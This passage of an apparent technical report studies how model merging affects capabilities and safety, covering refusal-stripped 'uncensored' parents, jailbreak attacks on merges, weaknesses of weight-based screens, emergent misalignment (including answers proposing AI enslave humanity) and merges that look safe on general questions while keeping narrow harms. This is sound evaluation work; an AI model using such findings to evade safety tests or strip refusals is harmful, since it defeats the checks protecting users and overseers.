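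Neither parent found the word more than 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained adapter found it 23.7% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà tried merging with a range of weights and with TIES, and these merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. These figures are for Qwen3-8B and exclude prompts on which the base model alone revealed the word. The exclusion matters because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that.

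Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create a capability of this kind. But their best merge beat its better parent by about three percentage points, so a best-parent ceiling would have failed here too. If this test used as many prompts as a related one (4,265), a score near 12% would have a standard error of about half a point, so random variation between prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The gain is less certain than that standard error implies, because this was the best of several merges and many prompts share the same secret word. The result is strong evidence that these merges fell well short of joint training, but it doesn't show that they gained nothing.

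### How much of the joint model a merge can reach

Zhou and Rodolà explain the shortfall geometrically. Treat each adapter's weight change as an arrow. Write $A$ and $B$ for the parents' changes and $J$ for the joint adapter's change. Task arithmetic can reach any point of the form $\alpha A + \beta B$, and these points form a flat plane. The closest one to $J$ comes from solving

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \lVert J - \alpha A - \beta B \rVert^2$$

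On Qwen3-8B, the closest point accounts for only 37% of the squared length of the joint adapter's change, $J$, which puts $J$ at about 53° to the plane. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures are 30% and 57°. Choosing separate coefficients for each part of the network raises the shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes are nearly at right angles to each other, so they hardly cancel. The merges fell short because much of the joint change lies in directions that neither parent has.

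The missing part matters, although the base model never found the word when only that part was added to it. When Zhou and Rodolà started from the closest point in the plane and gradually added the missing part back, accuracy rose almost in a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%.

The 37% share doesn't set a ceiling on capability. The point closest to the joint adapter scored 9.7%, but an equal-weight merge further away scored 12.6%. The joint adapter is also only one solution, and another point in the plane might find the word by a different method. TIES and DARE can leave the plane altogether because they drop individual entries from the task vectors. In practice, an evaluator can calculate the share only after training the joint model, which requires both parents' training data. At that point, it would be simpler to test what the joint model can do.

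### Why some skills combine and others don't

Language and mathematics skills combined well in the Japanese mathematics merge, as did coding and mathematics skills in the LoRA merge. At least three differences could explain why skills combined in these cases but not in the spouse-question and hidden-word cases. The base model may already have been able to combine the skills, the successful parents may have contributed procedures instead of new facts, or the researchers may have tuned the merge recipe on the target task.

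| Combination | What the parents add | Worked examples of joining them | Tuned on the target task | Merge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and mathematics | Language and procedures | None added | Yes | 52.0%, best parent 30.0% |
| The same parents, untuned TIES | Language and procedures | None added | No | 4.4%, best parent 30.0% |
| Mathematics and coding | Procedures | In the prompt | No | 21.1%, best parent 14.2% |
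| Spouses and homes, averaging | New facts | None | No | 0–7.8% |
| The same, with worked examples | New facts | In training | No | 2–14.7% |
| Spouses and homes, learned weights | New facts | None | Yes | 21% |
| Two activation oracles | Procedures | None | No | 12.6%, best parent 9.5% |

The table doesn't isolate any one cause, because the experiments also differ in their models, tests and recipes. It does show that a merge can succeed without tuning on the target task, as the mathematics and coding merge did, and can fail even when its parents have no new facts to chain, as the untuned TIES merge did.

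Prabhakar and colleagues tested mathematics and coding with a prompt that included eight worked examples of solving a problem by writing a program. The merged model was therefore given a pattern for combining the two skills and did not have to produce one itself. Chen and colleagues' routing results also suggest that such examples matter a great deal.

But a model can know how to chain facts and still fail to do so with a fact that an adapter has added. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to chain a fact it already knew with a new one. It succeeded 80% to 83% of the time when the new fact was in the prompt. When the new fact was in an adapter, it succeeded 3.1% of the time if the known fact came first and 0.25% if the new fact did. A separate network had generated these adapters directly from text, and the model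 had to answer without written reasoning, so this was not a test of merging.

Balesni and colleagues had more success with ordinary fine-tuning. They taught models facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, whose creator the models already knew. The models then answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out their reasoning. How a model acquired each fact therefore also seems to matter.

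**Facts and procedures.** Most of the successful merges involve at least one general procedure, such as writing in a language or solving problems step by step. Crisostomi reports that merges of a mathematics model with Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese models beat both parents by 10% to 20% on translated mathematics problems. To answer questions about a game, Prabhakar and colleagues' merge combined new facts from the game's manual with a general ability to answer questions.

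A plausible reason is that a weakened habit can still guide a model's writing, while a weakened fact may produce the wrong name. Chaining two facts also requires both to survive. Even a single adapter failed to chain new facts, which is consistent with this explanation.

Procedures can also fail to combine. Chen and colleagues trained separate adapters on mathematics problems at two levels of difficulty, then tested the averaged adapter on a harder level. A small general-purpose model improved from 5% to 10%, but a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from 68% to 34%. The training solutions were in plain language, whereas the mathematics models could also solve problems with code. A smaller mathematics model stopped using code after the merge, and the share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. The distinction between facts and procedures helps predict where merges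 will struggle, but it isn't enough to rule a merge out.

Tuning and a change of method together turned the Japanese merge from a failure into a success. Akiba and colleagues found that the best weights added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them.

Tuning helped even with the spouse questions. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging scored 3% and TIES 3.8%. Chen and colleagues then used Prabhakar and colleagues' method to learn the layer weights from half of the two-step questions, and the merged model scored 21% on the other half. The method has far too few adjustable numbers to memorise a hundred answers. It also multiplies out each adapter before adding the results, which avoids the cross-terms, so tuning may not account for the whole gain. Even so, testing only the standard recipes would have put the merge's accuracy at less than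 a fifth of what this method achieved.

The evidence best supports a combination of the three explanations. Merges seem most likely to work when they join general procedures and the model has a usable pattern for joining them. The merge recipe also has a large effect on how much ability survives. Pairs that only contribute separate facts are poor candidates, especially if the model has to answer immediately. No single experiment has varied all three conditions, so their relative importance is unknown.

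### What a developer may infer from a failure

A failed merge shows that one recipe did not combine the parents' skills on that test. This can justify giving the pair lower priority for further testing, but not excluding it. Before lowering its priority, a developer should check whether the merged model still has each separate skill. If it doesn't, the recipe may have destroyed the skills before they could combine, and the next step is to try larger coefficients or separate weights for each layer.

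The developer should also let the model write out its reasoning and include worked examples in the prompt. If it still fails, a stronger test would fine-tune both parents on harmless worked examples before merging them, since an attacker could do the same. The developer should check successes too. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a model seemed to chain an adapter's fact with one in the prompt 96% of the time. When they added a second chain with the same relations but different people and places, it chose the right answer less than 2% of the time, so it had apparently been picking the only answer of the right kind in the first test.

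Routing needs its own assessment because a limit that holds for merges would not cover it. A developer who publishes an adapter can't prevent others from using it alongside another one without merging them, and the spouse experiments show that a routed pair can succeed where the average fails.

It also gives little protection if the merged model can't chain facts in one step, because a user could ask it who Ann's spouse is and then where Ben lives. All these experiments used harmless skills, mostly with adapters for models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, so they can suggest which dangerous combinations to test first but can't rule any out.

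## Predicting whether a merge refuses or misbehaves

Testers keep refusals from affecting capability scores, so the scores don't show whether a merge will refuse a harmful request. An evaluator needs separate forecasts of how often the merge complies with harmful requests and how often it misbehaves when nobody has asked for harm. For compliance, the best-parent ceiling means that no merge answers more harmful requests than its most compliant parent or the base model.

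*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that a single misaligned parent could make a merged model unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues gave merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the responses. To address the problem, they generated artificial safety examples and used them to choose how to merge, which meant repeating the optimisation for every new merge. Later experiments found that the damage varies a great deal and that tests of the parents predict much of it.

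### Adding one parent to a safety-trained model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges for SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark they describe in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They started from instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These count as the base models here because both kinds of parent were made from them. One parent was an adapter trained on mathematics. The other was a public "uncensored" copy of the same instruct model, whose maker had removed its refusals. Ma and colleagues merged one parent at a time into each base, using four merging methods and five coefficients.

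Each merge received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A response counted as compliance only if both judge models classified it as unsafe. This rule matched human labels on 84 of 100 responses. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates for task arithmetic merges.

| Base and parent | Base alone | Coefficient 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
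| Qwen, uncensored | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama, uncensored | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At full strength, the uncensored parent raised compliance to 0.61 on Qwen and 0.54 on Llama, averaged over the four methods. The mathematics parent did not raise it on either model. The apparent increase in both models' refusals with the mathematics parent was mostly a scoring artifact. Much of it came from requests for copyrighted text, where the judges had flagged responses that passed a standard check for verbatim copying.

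Mistral complied with nearly half the requests to begin with, and the mathematics parent weakened its safety as much as the uncensored one did. Ma and colleagues think that almost any further change to the weights undoes weak safety training. Three base models are too few to establish that, but the result shows that a parent's description is a poor guide to whether the merge will refuse. A parent with a harmless purpose can also weaken a better-aligned base. An adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's compliance rate from 0.20 to 0.28.

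An ordinary capability test would not have shown any of this. The Qwen merge with the uncensored parent at coefficient 0.6 solved 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the base model, but complied with more than twice as many harmful requests.

### A straight-line forecast

Each of these merges adds a single task vector to the base, so with task arithmetic a coefficient of 1 gives the parent itself and lower ones give blends of the two. The experiment is therefore a good test of the simplest possible forecast, a straight line between the two compliance rates. If the base complies with a share $r_0$ of harmful requests and the parent with a share $r_1$, the forecast for a merge with coefficient $\lambda$ is

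$$\hat{r}(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,r_0 + \lambda\,r_1$$

For Qwen and the uncensored parent at coefficient 0.6, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.195 + 0.6 × 0.603 = 0.44, and the actual rate was 0.46. Across all 24 task-arithmetic merges with coefficients from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula is off by at most eight percentage points. None of the 24 complied with noticeably more requests than the more compliant of the base and the parent, so the ceiling also holds.

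The same reasoning explains why blending can help. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that merging a fine-tuned model with the model it was tuned from reduces the loss of safety. In the formula, this moves the model back towards the lower rate.

The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the task vector, not the method. But a merge with only one task vector has none of the conflicts that TIES and DARE are meant to reduce, so the similar results are weak evidence about merges of two or more specialists.

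### When two parents compete

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two parents that were trained from the same small model, Gemma-3-1B, for different kinds of safety. One was trained on about 262,000 examples to refuse deceptively worded harmful requests. The other was trained on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade the harmfulness of a prompt on a four-level scale. All the merges gave the parents equal weight.

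| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The straight-line forecast fails badly here. It predicts that the merge will refuse 44% of harmful prompts and grade 39% correctly, but the merge made by plain averaging refused 81% and graded 13% correctly. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes. The refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as large as the grading parent's in every layer, so it dominated the merge even when the two were weighted equally. The two vectors were almost at right angles, which rules out the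 explanation that they pointed in opposite directions and cancelled.

Refusal dominated in this case, but the larger task vector could equally belong to a parent that has lost its refusals. An evaluator can calculate the vectors' sizes from the weights before merging, and should distrust a straight-line prediction when one vector is several times larger than the other.

To reduce the difference, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, after which it refused 77.0% of harmful prompts on its own. Merges of the new pair refused 58.8% with plain averaging, 69.2% with TIES and 29.2% with DARE and TIES. The choice of method therefore changed the refusal rate by up to 40 percentage points for the same pair of parents, which Ma and colleagues' single-parent merges could not show. Grading recovered little, reaching 20.0% with DARE and TIES and at most 10.5% with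 the other methods, so size is probably only part of the explanation. These results also come from a single pair of parents with 1 billion parameters each.

Damage from merging can distort the safety score too. A model that has lost its abilities may refuse everything, or produce text too garbled to help anyone. Examples in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) show judge models giving unreliable verdicts on incoherent answers from fine-tuned models. A low compliance rate is reassuring only if the merged model still works, so the evaluator should report a capability score beside it.

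### Passing fixed prompts and failing under attack

In the tests so far, each model received a fixed prompt once, but someone who wants a harmful answer will try harder. Ma and colleagues therefore attacked some of the models with several known techniques, using 50 of the 400 requests, chosen at random. The table shows results for the quickest attack, with both parents at coefficient 0.6.

| Base | Base: fixed prompts | Base: attack | Mathematics merge: fixed prompts | Mathematics merge: attack | Uncensored merge: fixed prompts | Uncensored merge: attack |
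|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

On fixed prompts, the Gemma mathematics merge looked the safest, complying with 2% of requests. Under attack it complied with 60%, but the unmerged Gemma base was already at 64%. The two Qwen models were also weak before merging. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen merge scored 16 points higher than its base, but that is a difference of eight requests out of 50 and could be chance. For the mathematics merges, a harder test of the base would have predicted most of the weakness that the fixed prompts missed.

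Phi-4-mini shows why an evaluator should attack every parent, not only the base. The base and the mathematics merge both resisted attack well, but the merge with the uncensored parent complied with 72% of requests, against 16% for the base. Compliance on the fixed prompts had given some warning, rising from 12% to 42%. Ma and colleagues do not report an attack on the uncensored parent, so it is unknown whether that parent's rate would have been an upper limit for the merge's.

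Measured compliance also depends on the choice of attack. A slower attack, which took about three hours per model, got 4% compliance from the Gemma mathematics merge, compared with 60% for the quick attack. On the Phi-4-mini mathematics merge, the slow attack got 32% and the quick one 14%. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have badly underestimated compliance in one of the models. It is safer to use several attacks and keep each model's highest rate, though a more skilled attacker might still do better.

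Llama resisted more consistently. Its mathematics merges complied with 22% to 24% of requests under the quick attack and at most 12% under the slow one, even when Ma and colleagues ran the slow attack for five times as many steps on one merge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama looked about equally safe on fixed prompts, scoring 0.20 and 0.17. A ceiling based on fixed prompts therefore applies only to such prompts.

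These rates are also rather general for a danger assessment. Of the 50 requests, eight concerned chemical or biological harm and seven concerned cyber attacks, while thirteen asked for copyrighted text. A merge could have a low overall rate and still comply with most of the chemical, biological and cyber requests. The evaluator should calculate a separate rate for each dangerous subject, which takes far more than eight requests per subject. The models here have at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that larger ones merge in the same way.

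### Screening parents by their weights

A hub with thousands of models might prefer a check that needs no prompts at all. Ma and colleagues tried one based on the geometry of the weights. They subtracted an uncensored copy of a model from the original and found the few directions in each layer that account for most of the difference. Call the space that these directions span $S$, and write $P_S\tau$ for the part of a task vector $\tau$ that lies in it. The screen calculates

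$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \frac{\lVert P_S\,\tau \rVert^2}{\lVert \tau \rVert^2}$$

An overlap near 1 means that a parent's weight changes lie almost entirely along the directions connected with refusal. Adapters for mathematics, coding, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001, while the uncensored parents had about 0.99. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the directions came from a model made in the same way as those parents.

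Other uncensored parents gave quite different values. In the table, the forecasts apply the straight-line formula to Qwen2.5-7B at coefficient 0.6.

| How the parent lost its refusals | Overlap | Compliance of the parent alone | Forecast for the merge | Actual merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method as the reference copy | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| A different version of that method | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
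| Further training | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The last parent had the same overlap as a mathematics adapter, so the screen would have passed it, yet it raised the merge's compliance from 0.20 to 0.47. A direct test of the parent would have caught this, and the forecast from that test was only about one point off. For the middle parent, the forecast was 13 points too low, though the parent's own compliance rate was still a valid upper bound on the merge's.

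Ma and colleagues also surveyed six public models that their makers present as uncensored. Five complied with between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, and their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. So although a high overlap is a good reason to suspect a model, a low one doesn't show that the model is safe. Ma and colleagues say that testing a parent directly is more sensitive than measuring its overlap.

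They used the same directions to repair merges, by removing the overlapping part of the task vector before adding it. This brought the first merge in the table from 0.46 back to 0.18 and the second from 0.62 to 0.42, but left the third at 0.45. Even the successful repair did not reduce Qwen's existing weakness to the quick attack, under which the repaired merge complied with 76% of requests, the same as the unmerged base.

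A better screen combines weights with internal activity. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compares a model with a trusted reference copy to detect whether its refusals have been stripped out, or "abliterated". One score measures how strongly the model's internal activity still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other measures how far the weight changes concentrate in a single direction. Hurtado standardised the two scores and added them.

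On 57 stripped models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges, the combined score ranked a random stripped model above a random harmless one 95% of the time. With a threshold set for these models, it missed four of the 57. For model families that Hurtado left out when setting the threshold, it caught 90% of stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones.

Suppose a hub screens 1,000 models, of which 50 have lost their refusals. At those rates, the screen would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 105 harmless models, so fewer than a third of the flags would be correct. That is accurate enough for deciding which parents to test first. The method still works if the evaluator mistakenly uses the wrong clean version of a model as the reference, but the evaluator does need a clean version they can trust. The true false-alarm rate may also be higher, because the sample included no models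 trained to refuse *more*, and the weight score alone cannot be used to distinguish those from models stripped of their refusals.

### Misbehaviour that nobody trained for

Refusal tests don't cover a model that volunteers harmful advice or expresses hostile aims in answer to an innocent question. Seemingly unrelated training can cause this behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to coding, an effect they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

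Researchers dispute how easily this misalignment appears and disappears. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved training examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in the length of the example answers. An evaluator should therefore measure the behaviour in each parent rather than infer it from the kind of training data.

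Zhou and Rodolà, whose merges of activation oracles fell short of joint training, also studied how merging affects emergent misalignment. They used public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter had a narrow harm, bad advice on its own subject, and a broad one, misaligned answers to general questions. A judge model scored the answers, and its verdicts matched a human's on 90% of a sample of 62.

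They merged the medical adapter with either the financial adapter, which shares its broad misbehaviour, or a harmless one. The table shows how much of that misbehaviour remained. For merges with the financial adapter, 100% is the linear interpolation between the two parents' rates, and for merges with the harmless adapter, it is the medical adapter's own rate.

| Weight of the partner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
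|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, partner shares it | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, partner shares it | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When both parents misbehave, tests of the parents predict the merge well. The straight line is slightly too high, which is the safer error for an upper bound. When only one parent misbehaves, the line is far too high: it predicts that half the misbehaviour will survive an equal blend with a harmless partner, but almost none does. One misbehaving parent therefore doesn't generally make the merge misbehave, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

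### Why a merge can look safer than it is

Merging reduces the narrow harm less than it reduces broad misbehaviour. With the harmless partner at a weight of 0.4, the Qwen merge kept 10% of the medical adapter's broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. If the adapter alone gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, the merge would give them to 3% of general questions and 22% of medical ones, and a tester who asked only general questions would probably pass it.

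Zhou and Rodolà found the same order with all four adapters and with three different harmless partners. The broad misbehaviour had faded significantly more than the narrow harm in 44 of the 56 combinations they measured, and the narrow harm had not faded significantly more in any of them. The other 12 were mostly merges with so little of the partner that neither behaviour had changed much, or so much that both were nearly gone.

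A further experiment suggests why. Zhou and Rodolà took single, unmerged adapters and kept only a random subset of each one's weight changes. When they kept 60%, the Qwen adapters retained about 30% of their narrow harm but never more than about 10% of their broad misbehaviour. The narrow behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly in the weights, so it survives more damage. Keeping the largest changes instead of random ones preserved most of both behaviours, even when only a quarter of the changes remained.

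The merging method affects how much of the harmful behaviour remains. With a harmless partner at a weight of 0.2, a linear merge of the Qwen medical adapter kept 55% of the broad misbehaviour and 70% of the narrow harm, while TIES kept 26% and 50%. Methods that people choose because they preserve useful skills removed the most harmful behaviour here, but they too left a larger share of the narrow harm than of the broad misbehaviour.

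For these results, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the harmless partners so that their weight changes were as large as those of the misaligned adapter, a condition that hobbyists' merges rarely meet. Without rescaling, a mathematics adapter gave the same pattern, but a strongly aligned adapter trained to retrieve information removed both kinds of misbehaviour when it made up only 10% of the merge. As in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, a coefficient alone doesn't show how much influence a parent will have. Zhou and Rodolà also merged only adapters, and merges of fully fine-tuned models might behave differently. Bad medical and financial advice is also very different from help with a biological attack, although the warning about general questions should apply to any narrow harm.

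Merging might also bring back behaviour that one parent's training had suppressed, but the evidence is weak. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) reports that models showed their reasoning, despite instructions not to, 3 to 15 times as often after merging. However, that figure compares one adapter with the other, each at full strength, so neither model in the comparison is a mixture. Visible reasoning also isn't harmful in itself.

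Evaluators should test each parent, and any merge built from it, with questions on the subjects that the parent's training covered. This requires knowing what the training data was about, and many public models don't come with that information. General questions also help, but finding no misbehavior with them is weak evidence of safety once merging with a harmless model has diluted the effects of the parent's training.

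### Parents from unknown sources

All these forecasts assume that a parent's behaviour under test reflects what it contributes to a merge. That assumption can be doubtful even for ordinary parents, and Song and Zheng warn that careless merging may spread or amplify security weaknesses in the parent models. Ma and colleagues also cite research on parents deliberately built to pass safety tests on their own but make a merge unsafe.

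Good test results for a parent from an unknown source therefore do not limit what its merges will agree to do. A high compliance rate is still a reason to reject the parent, but a low rate applies only to the parent itself, so the evaluator has to test the finished merge as though nobody had tested its parents. Where the evaluator can choose, it is better to use parents from accountable developers, with a documented history from the base model onwards, and to check that the weights match the ones the developer published.

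## Choosing which merges to test

A hundred fine-tunes of one base model can be combined into 4,950 pairs or 161,700 groups of three. With four merging methods and five coefficients, the pairs alone give 99,000 possible merges, so an evaluator can test only a tiny share.

These merges are quick to make. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged nine 7-billion-parameter models in about four minutes. Testing takes longer. Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, needed about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card to evaluate one merge on school mathematics problems. At that speed, testing the 99,000 pairwise merges would take 344 days on one card, and testing the same twenty recipes on every group of three models would take 31 years. Danger tests can be much slower. Ma and colleagues'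 slow attack took about three hours per model, which would come to 34 years for the 99,000 pairwise merges.

Real collections are often larger than a hundred. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, found 958 usable public adapters for a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These form 458,403 pairs and about 146 million groups of three. Coefficients can take any value, and each layer can have its own. Akizuki and colleagues merged two parents with 32 layers each, so one recipe had 64 coefficients. Even with only five possible values per coefficient, that one pair would have about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> recipes.

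Cleaning the list of parents helps a little. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked some public Llama adapters and found one whose weight changes were too small to have any effect and another made for a different version of the base model. Public lists also contain near-copies. In November 2026, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) counted 8,530 adapter repositories for seven base models, and ten authors had uploaded 32% of them. An evaluator can test one adapter from each group of near-copies first.

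Partners that don't exist yet are a harder problem. Adding one fine-tune to a list of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. If 99 fine-tunes already exist, a developer about to publish another could test it with each of them, using two merging recipes, in 198 tests. But the most dangerous partner might appear a month later. The developer can train stand-ins for future partners, but only for those it thinks of. For example, it could train a specialist in long-term planning to merge with a model that knows virology.

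### What random sampling proves

Suppose that a share $p$ of the merges on a list are dangerous. The chance that $n$ random draws miss all of them is $(1-p)^n$. If an evaluator tests 300 merges and finds none dangerous, the 95% upper limit on $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 1\%$$

This limit still allows about 1,600 dangerous merges in a list of all 161,700 groups of three, each merged by one recipe. It also assumes that the test detects every dangerous merge. If the test detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If the list contained only one dangerous merge, the evaluator would have to test about 154,000 merges to have a 95% chance of including it.

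Random sampling is least likely to detect danger that comes from complementary parents, which tests of individual parents are also most likely to miss. If the danger comes from two particular parents together, only 98 groups of three contain both, and 300 random draws will miss them all 83% of the time. If one parent makes every merge that includes it dangerous, 4,851 groups, or 3% of the list, contain it, and 300 draws will almost certainly include one of them. But tests of that parent would probably have revealed the problem already.

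The 1% limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who needs only one dangerous merge and can use the parents' descriptions and test scores to choose which merges to try.

### The merging scaling law

Wang, Gu and colleagues studied how a merge's loss changes with the number of parents. They trained nine specialists from each of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Five specialised in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding. They then built 10,866 merges by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For random sets of $k$ parents, the average loss closely followed

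$$\mathbb{E}[L] = L_\infty + \frac{A}{k+b}$$

$L_\infty$ is the floor that the average loss approaches as the number of parents grows, and it was lower for larger models. $A$ sets the size of the improvement, and $b$ is a small correction. The fits explained more than 98% of the variation in average loss, and the same formula worked for Llama and Gemma models.

The formula follows from how these recipes set the coefficients. They always add up to the same total, $c$, so each parent gets $c/k$. Write $\mu$ for the average task vector in the pool and $\varepsilon$ for the amount by which a particular set differs from that average:

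$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + c\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Cov}(\varepsilon) = \frac{c^2\,\Sigma}{k}$$

$\Sigma$ measures how much the parents' task vectors vary. Where the loss curves upwards, random deviations raise the loss on average by half the curvature times the variance of the deviations. This variance shrinks as $1/k$, so adding parents moves a merge towards the average of the pool.

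Most of the improvement comes from the first few parents. With $b = 0$, merging two parents gives 56% of the improvement that merging nine would give, and merging three gives 75%. In the experiments, the median set of five parents reached 85% and the median set of six reached 90%. Adding a seventh or eighth parent changes the average very little, which is a reason to spend most tests on small merges.

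The floor is the limit of an average, so merging a particular set can give a loss below it. The law covers only the loss on ordinary text. Wang, Gu and colleagues do not claim that test scores follow the same formula, and they leave safety to later work.

They also found that sets become more alike as they grow. For plain averaging at 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the loss between sets fell from 0.031 with two parents to about 0.006 with eight. Much of this fall comes from the small pool. Any two sets of eight chosen from nine parents have at least seven in common, so their merges are bound to be similar. For sets of $k$ drawn from a pool of $M$, the standard sampling formula is

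$$\text{variance} \propto \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{M-k}{M-1}$$

With nine parents in the pool, the predicted variance falls 28-fold between sets of two and sets of eight, close to the measured fall. With a hundred parents in the pool, it would fall only about fourfold, which would halve the standard deviation. In another experiment, with sixteen specialists, the standard deviation rose from 0.031 with two parents to 0.046 with six, then fell to 0.016 with fourteen.

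The difference between the average set and the most extreme one is clearer in test scores. Wang, Gu and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge every combination of five specialist Llama models, each with 8 billion parameters. The table gives their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and their harmful-compliance rates on HarmBench.

| Parents merged | Mathematics, average set | Mathematics, best set | Compliance, average set | Compliance, highest set |
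|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 46.8% | 52.4% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 22.3% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 38.8% | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 32.4% | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 27.2% | 57.2% | 57.2% |

With each added parent, the average mathematics score rises and the best score falls. Someone who wants a good all-round model would therefore merge all five, but a danger assessment depends on the highest-scoring set. Compliance among the pairs ranged from 13.8% to 71.9%, so their average of 49.2% is a poor guide to any one pair. The most compliant pair and the most compliant group of three also exceeded the most compliant parent by five or six points. That difference could be chance, since the test used only a few hundred requests. The comparison also leaves out the base model, which should be included in the ceiling.

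### Clearing many parents at once

An evaluator could test just one merge of all hundred parents if finding no dangerous capability in it ruled out that capability in every parent and every smaller merge. Laboratories do something similar when they test a mixture of blood samples and, if it is negative, treat everyone in the group as uninfected. This works only if one infected sample remains detectable after mixing.

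In a merge, one parent's skill can fade until no test can detect it. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter for each of 62 harmless tasks, and these scored 65.7% on average, compared with 46.7% for the base model. When they averaged each adapter with random public ones, 30 in total, the merge scored 53.6%, four points more than a similar merge without it. When they averaged each adapter with all 958 public ones, the merge scored 49.6%, compared with 49.5% without it, so a test could not have shown whether the adapter was included.

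Adding another parent to a merge can also hide a danger that the other parents produce together. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' experiment, the most compliant merge of two parents answered 71.9% of harmful requests. Adding a third parent that refused most requests brought this down to 16.6%. An evaluator who tested only the three-way merge could have wrongly cleared the two-way merge.

Giving every parent a coefficient of 1 would prevent the dilution but could move the weights too far. If a hundred task vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, adding them all moves the weights ten times as far as adding one. The merged model may then be too damaged to show any skill, including dangerous ones.

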